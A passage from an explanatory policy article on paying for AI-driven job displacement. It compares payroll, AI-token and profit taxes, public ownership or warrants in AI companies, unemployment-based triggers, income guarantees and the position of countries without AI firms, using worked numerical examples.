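| OpenAI's measures | Indicators that cross set thresholds | Cash, training, wage insurance | More tax on capital and AI gains | Until conditions stabilise |
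| Casar's bill | Starts at once and grows with unemployment | Publicly funded jobs | Tax on AI tokens or sales | No stated end |

### Whether the money grows as jobs disappear

In the illustrative scenario, 8 million workers lose $480 billion a year in wages. Social Security and Medicare taxes take 15.3% of most wages, so the government would lose about $73 billion a year from those taxes while needing $240 billion a year to replace half the lost pay. Any programme that relies on payroll contributions, including AI Displacement Insurance, would also lose revenue as claims rose.

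Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, examine how a fall in wages as a share of national output would affect tax revenue. If wages are a share s of output and the government taxes them at a rate t, the tax raises t × s of output. A 30% rate raises 17% of output when wages are 57% of output, but would raise only 6% if wages shrank to 20%. A higher rate would increase revenue only up to a point, because people would work less. In their model, the maximum revenue from a wage tax falls towards zero as a share of output when capital's share approaches 100%.

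ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes taxing AI use, argues in *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* that AI is unlikely to reduce tax revenue. It calculates that labour's share of income would have to drop from 57% to 52% in a single year before total revenue fell. If the government took 30% of wages and 15% of other income, for example, that drop would cut revenue from 23.6% of output to 22.8%, and economic growth of a little over 3% would make up for it. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that labour's share is near its historical average.

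This is a good argument against panic about federal revenue as a whole. It applies less to state unemployment funds, which get no money from taxes on profits. Even steady revenue would not be enough if many more people needed help.

A tax on AI would grow with AI use but start from a small base. AI companies' total revenue is hard to measure, partly because Google and Microsoft sell a lot of their AI inside other products. At the bill's opening rate of 3%, every $100 billion of taxable sales would bring in $3 billion, so raising $240 billion would take $8 trillion of sales, about a quarter of US GDP. Each rate below would raise $240 billion in one year from a different source. The figures for profits and spending are rough.

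| What the government taxes | Yearly size | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' sales, if they were $200 billion | $200 billion | 120% |
| AI companies' sales, if they reached $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 24% |
| US corporate profits | about $4 trillion | 6% |
| US consumer spending | about $20 trillion | 1.2% |

The 6% would come on top of existing taxes on profits. The official rate would have to rise by more than 6 percentage points, because deductions make taxable profits smaller than total profits. Even so, profits could plausibly cover the cost of the scenario, while AI sales could not.

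Most of the gain from AI would go to the firms that use it. In the earlier example of $20,000 AI systems replacing the scenario's workers, employers would save $320 billion a year, while AI companies would sell only $160 billion more. A 3% tax on the AI sales would raise $4.8 billion. The existing 21% federal tax on corporate profits would raise about $67 billion if employers kept all their savings. If competition made them cut prices instead, the savings would go to customers, and a consumption tax could collect some of the money. Korinek and Lockwood favour consumption taxes for this stage because they apply to spending whether the money came from wages, profits or inherited wealth. But displaced workers would pay these taxes too.

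Casar disagrees about profits, telling the New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, while a tax on AI grows along with unemployment. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), he also points out that employers may dismiss people before AI companies make a profit. That is a problem for a tax on AI companies' profits alone, but a tax on all corporate profits would include the employers, who save money as soon as they cut their payrolls. However, profits fall in recessions, so a government would have to borrow if displacement came with one.

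### Owning part of the companies

Public ownership could raise more than a tax on AI sales. Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a one-off tax that would give the government half the shares of large AI companies, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). A public fund would hold the shares and pay Americans a 5% dividend each year. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* puts the stake at about $7 trillion, so the payments would total about $350 billion a year.

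That is more than the scenario's $240 billion, but it would be split among all Americans, so a worker who had just lost a $60,000 salary would get about $1,000 a year, the same as everyone else. AI companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund might have to sell shares to make the payments, possibly after their price had fallen.

Bores would have the government take warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose the government gets warrants on 100 million shares of an AI company at $500 each while the shares trade at $200. If the price reaches $1,000, the government can buy at $500, sell at $1,000 and make $50 billion. If the price never passes $500, the warrants are worthless. Bores would set the fixed price so high that the warrants pay only if AI companies are extremely successful at replacing workers, which is when people would most need the money.

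The share price is an imperfect measure of job losses. Cheap rival models could take most of the business, and employers could then displace millions of people while the shares stayed at $200. The shares could also soar because AI had helped to discover new drugs, even if few people lost their jobs.

### When payments would begin

Bores wants economic conditions, "not political discretion", to start the payments, but his conditions would be hard to write into law. Labour force participation fell in the year to November 2026, although unemployment was low. It also falls when many people retire, so a loosely drafted trigger could already have started payments without mass displacement. The productivity trigger would require someone to decide how much of the growth came from AI, and statisticians revise productivity figures long after first publishing them.

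Unemployment is a simpler trigger, but it can be slow. According to *AI Tax Coming* (Kumaresan, 2026), Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii planned a bill that would start a federal response if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two consecutive quarters. In the scenario, the rate would rise from 4.0% by roughly 0.2 percentage points a month. The quarterly average would pass 5.5% in the third quarter, and the response would begin after the fourth. By then 4 million people would have lost their jobs, and up to 2 million of them would have used up 26 weeks of state benefits. If one in ten of the 4 million had found work or stopped looking, the response would begin three months later.

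A trigger based on how much unemployment has risen would work sooner. The economist Claudia Sahm's recession rule is triggered when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The scenario would reach that threshold in four or five months. But the rule was also triggered in 2024, and no recession followed.

Anthropic's 10% level is much further off. Unemployment in the scenario peaks at about 8.7%, and reaching 10% would take roughly 10 million more unemployed people than there are now. Anthropic says its figures are approximate and wants governments to watch participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income as well. Casar's bill uses a broader measure of unemployment that includes people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there are none. That would count some of the people who give up,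 but not a 60-year-old who decides to retire early.

Payments can also end too soon. If unemployment settled at 9% because the old jobs never came back, conditions would be stable, and support might stop under OpenAI's plan. The existing Extended Benefits programme has the same flaw.

A late trigger does less damage if the programme is already running, because new schemes are slow to set up. Anthropic notes that many states took months to pay extended benefits during the pandemic, when old computer systems could not handle the number of claims. Casar's tax would start at a low rate, so the government would have a working tax and a staffed agency before unemployment rose. Marinescu would also start the Digital Dividend with a tax close to zero.

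Any Congress can repeal a trigger that an earlier one passed. Casar's bill would also let the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, and mass unemployment might well count as one. Politicians could put pressure on the statistics too. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report, and a president would have even more reason to care about the figures if they could trigger hundreds of billions of dollars in spending. In Empiricrafting's podcast interview *Ioana Marinescu on insuring workers*, Marinescu argues for acting early, because people will agree more easily to set money aside while nobody knows who will win and who will lose.

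One big advantage of a national trigger is that no official has to decide whether AI cost a particular worker her job. Under AI Adjustment Insurance, officials would have to decide this. Marinescu suggests checking whether the worker was in a highly exposed occupation and whether her employer had recently bought AI software, and accepts that officials would sometimes get it wrong. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends making ordinary unemployment insurance ready for any shock, which would avoid the question. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* also supports expanding programmes that cover all workers.

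### From insurance to a permanent income

Insurance pays people who have suffered a loss, roughly in proportion to that loss and usually for a limited time. An income guarantee pays people whether or not they have lost anything, with no end date. Marinescu thinks insurance suits a short rise in unemployment, but lasting, economy-wide joblessness calls for an income guarantee.

Anthropic's top tier shows how a programme could move from insurance towards a guarantee. Suppose a bookkeeper who earned $60,000 and a cashier who earned $30,000 both lose their jobs and never find new ones. In the first year they might each get half their old pay, which is $30,000 for the bookkeeper and $15,000 for the cashier. By the fifth year they might both get $18,000. Anthropic argues that paying people in proportion to their old wages is hard to justify once displacement has lasted for years.

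The cost pushes in the same direction. Suppose everyone in work pays the same share of their wages, and the money gives everyone out of work half the average wage. If u is the share of the workforce without jobs, the tax has to be

0.5 × u ÷ (1 − u)

The tax that funds the benefit is 2.6% of pay when 5% of people are out of work. It rises to 5.6% when 10% are out of work, 17% at 25%, and 50% at 50%. When 5% are out of work for a few months at a time, the tax is like an insurance premium, because most of the people paying it could need the benefit themselves. When 25% are out of work for good, one group pays every year to support another. Many recipients would be young people who had never had a job to insure.

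Nobody will know at first whether displaced workers face two bad years or a permanent change, so Marinescu proposes running both programmes. The Digital Dividend would pay out only the returns on a fund built from the tax revenue, so it would be tiny at first. If the tax raised $10 billion a year and earned 5% in the fund, the fund would hold about $126 billion after ten years, and the returns would give each of roughly 275 million adults $23 a year. The dividend would be useful mainly because the government could scale it up quickly.

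Paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost $3.3 trillion a year, equal to most of total corporate profits. Paying the same amount only to the scenario's 8 million displaced workers would cost $96 billion. Andrey Fradkin, one of the podcast's hosts, objects that mass displacement could arrive long before the growth that would pay for a guarantee. If AI added half a percentage point a year to growth, as he suggests it might, the gain after five years would be worth about $230 a month per adult, even if the government took all of it. Marinescu replies that the technologists who predict mass unemployment usually predict very fast growth too, so a large payment would be affordable in the world where people needed it. This reply leaves a serious gap if AI can replace many workers but is only slightly cheaper than they were.

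Some critics object to the idea whatever it costs. Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that earlier safety nets failed and that new ones could leave millions of workers idle. Marinescu thinks the risk of idleness matters much less when vacancies are scarce. Casar shares some of the critics' worry and calls a small universal income "dystopic", so his bill pays for jobs instead. If each job cost $60,000, employing all 8 million displaced workers would cost $480 billion a year, twice as much as replacing half their pay, though the public would get childcare and new buildings. Hiring through competitive grants would also be slower than paying benefits.

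Korinek and Lockwood consider a much more extreme case, in which AI systems produce most of the economy's output and use much of it to expand themselves. Taxes on wages and human spending would then raise little, so they suggest taxing the AI systems' capital directly. Taxing more of it now leaves less capital to grow for later. In their simple model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. Payments funded by this tax would work like a public pension for everybody, and people could receive them without showing a loss.

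### Slower adoption and firms that leave

ITIF mainly objects that token taxes make it more expensive for firms to adopt technology that raises productivity. At the bill's opening rate of 3%, the tax would add only $600 a year to the cost of a $20,000 AI system, while an employer pays $4,590 in payroll tax on a $60,000 worker. Casar calls the payroll tax saving a tax break for automation, and his tax would cancel only part of it.

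To pay for the whole scenario, a tax on $160 billion of AI sales would need a rate of 150%, which would raise the price of the $20,000 system to $50,000. Employers would still save $10,000 a year on each job, but many would decide that the saving wasn't worth the upheaval. If the system cost $42,000 before tax, the rate would have to be 71%, and the price with tax would be $72,000. Employers would then keep their workers, and the tax would raise nothing. The tax would also make AI more expensive for employers that dismissed nobody, such as a hospital that used it to check scans.

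Korinek and Lockwood would apply an ordinary sales tax to tokens when the final customer is a person and leave business use untaxed. Casar would instead charge big corporations more than individuals. He sees slower adoption as partly a benefit because it delays layoffs and gives people time to adapt. Marinescu cites theoretical work that supports a slight slowdown when displaced workers can't easily borrow or change jobs. A tax on profits or consumption looks better for raising money, while a tax on business use of AI makes more sense for slowing layoffs, though the government shouldn't then count on the revenue.

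Firms might also move abroad. A tax on sales to American customers would mostly withstand this, because an AI company that moved to Singapore would still owe it on sales in Ohio. Seth Benzell, the podcast's other host, points out that customers could hide where they are, and Marinescu accepts that some evasion is unavoidable. Models that anyone can download are harder to tax, since there may be no sale. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, a company that runs such a model would pay the tax itself if it used the model to cut its workforce costs. Officials would then have to prove why the company cut those costs, which was the hardest part of adapting TAA to AI.

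A demand for half a company's shares is probably more likely to drive firms away. Existing companies could not easily escape it, but founders might start new ones elsewhere. Warrants would cost investors much less, since investors would give up only part of an exceptional gain. Casar answers the objection that taxes would help China overtake the United States by saying that he is not interested in a race to the bottom in which workers in both countries lose.

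### Countries with no AI companies to tax

Most countries host no leading AI company and could lose jobs without gaining the profits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models this by assuming that foreigners own some fraction of the AI used in a country. If a country spends $10 billion a year on AI services and foreigners own 90% of them, $9 billion goes abroad and only $1 billion becomes income at home. This affects residents as if the AI systems kept the $9 billion.

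A sales tax would help a country like this because it could cover all $10 billion, though local buyers would probably bear much of the cost. It would not help a country that loses export work. Call centres and similar services employ more than a million people in the Philippines. If an American bank replaces its Manila call centre with an AI system running in Virginia, nobody in the Philippines buys the system or profits from it, so the government there has no sale or profit to tax, even though it collects less income tax and has more claimants.

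One answer is for countries to share the revenue. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes raising the global minimum tax on the most profitable digital companies, building on the 15% minimum that governments negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That deal took years, and in Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* the tax expert Xavier Oberson warns that a deal on taxing AI could take as long. The US government would also have to let other countries tax income that it could tax itself, and it has little reason to do so.

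A government that can't tax foreign AI companies can still buy shares in them, or in a broad index fund. If a country held $5 billion in such a fund and AI doubled its value, the gain would replace half the pay of a million workers earning $6,000 a year for about 20 months. Growiec and colleagues think that sharing out the ownership of capital, or the income from it, is the most likely way to reduce inequality permanently once AI can do all essential work. But governments would have to invest before share prices rose, and the countries most at risk have the least to invest. Anthropic notes that only 52% of the world's people have any social protection, so many governments would also have to set up a way to pay people before they could share any gains.
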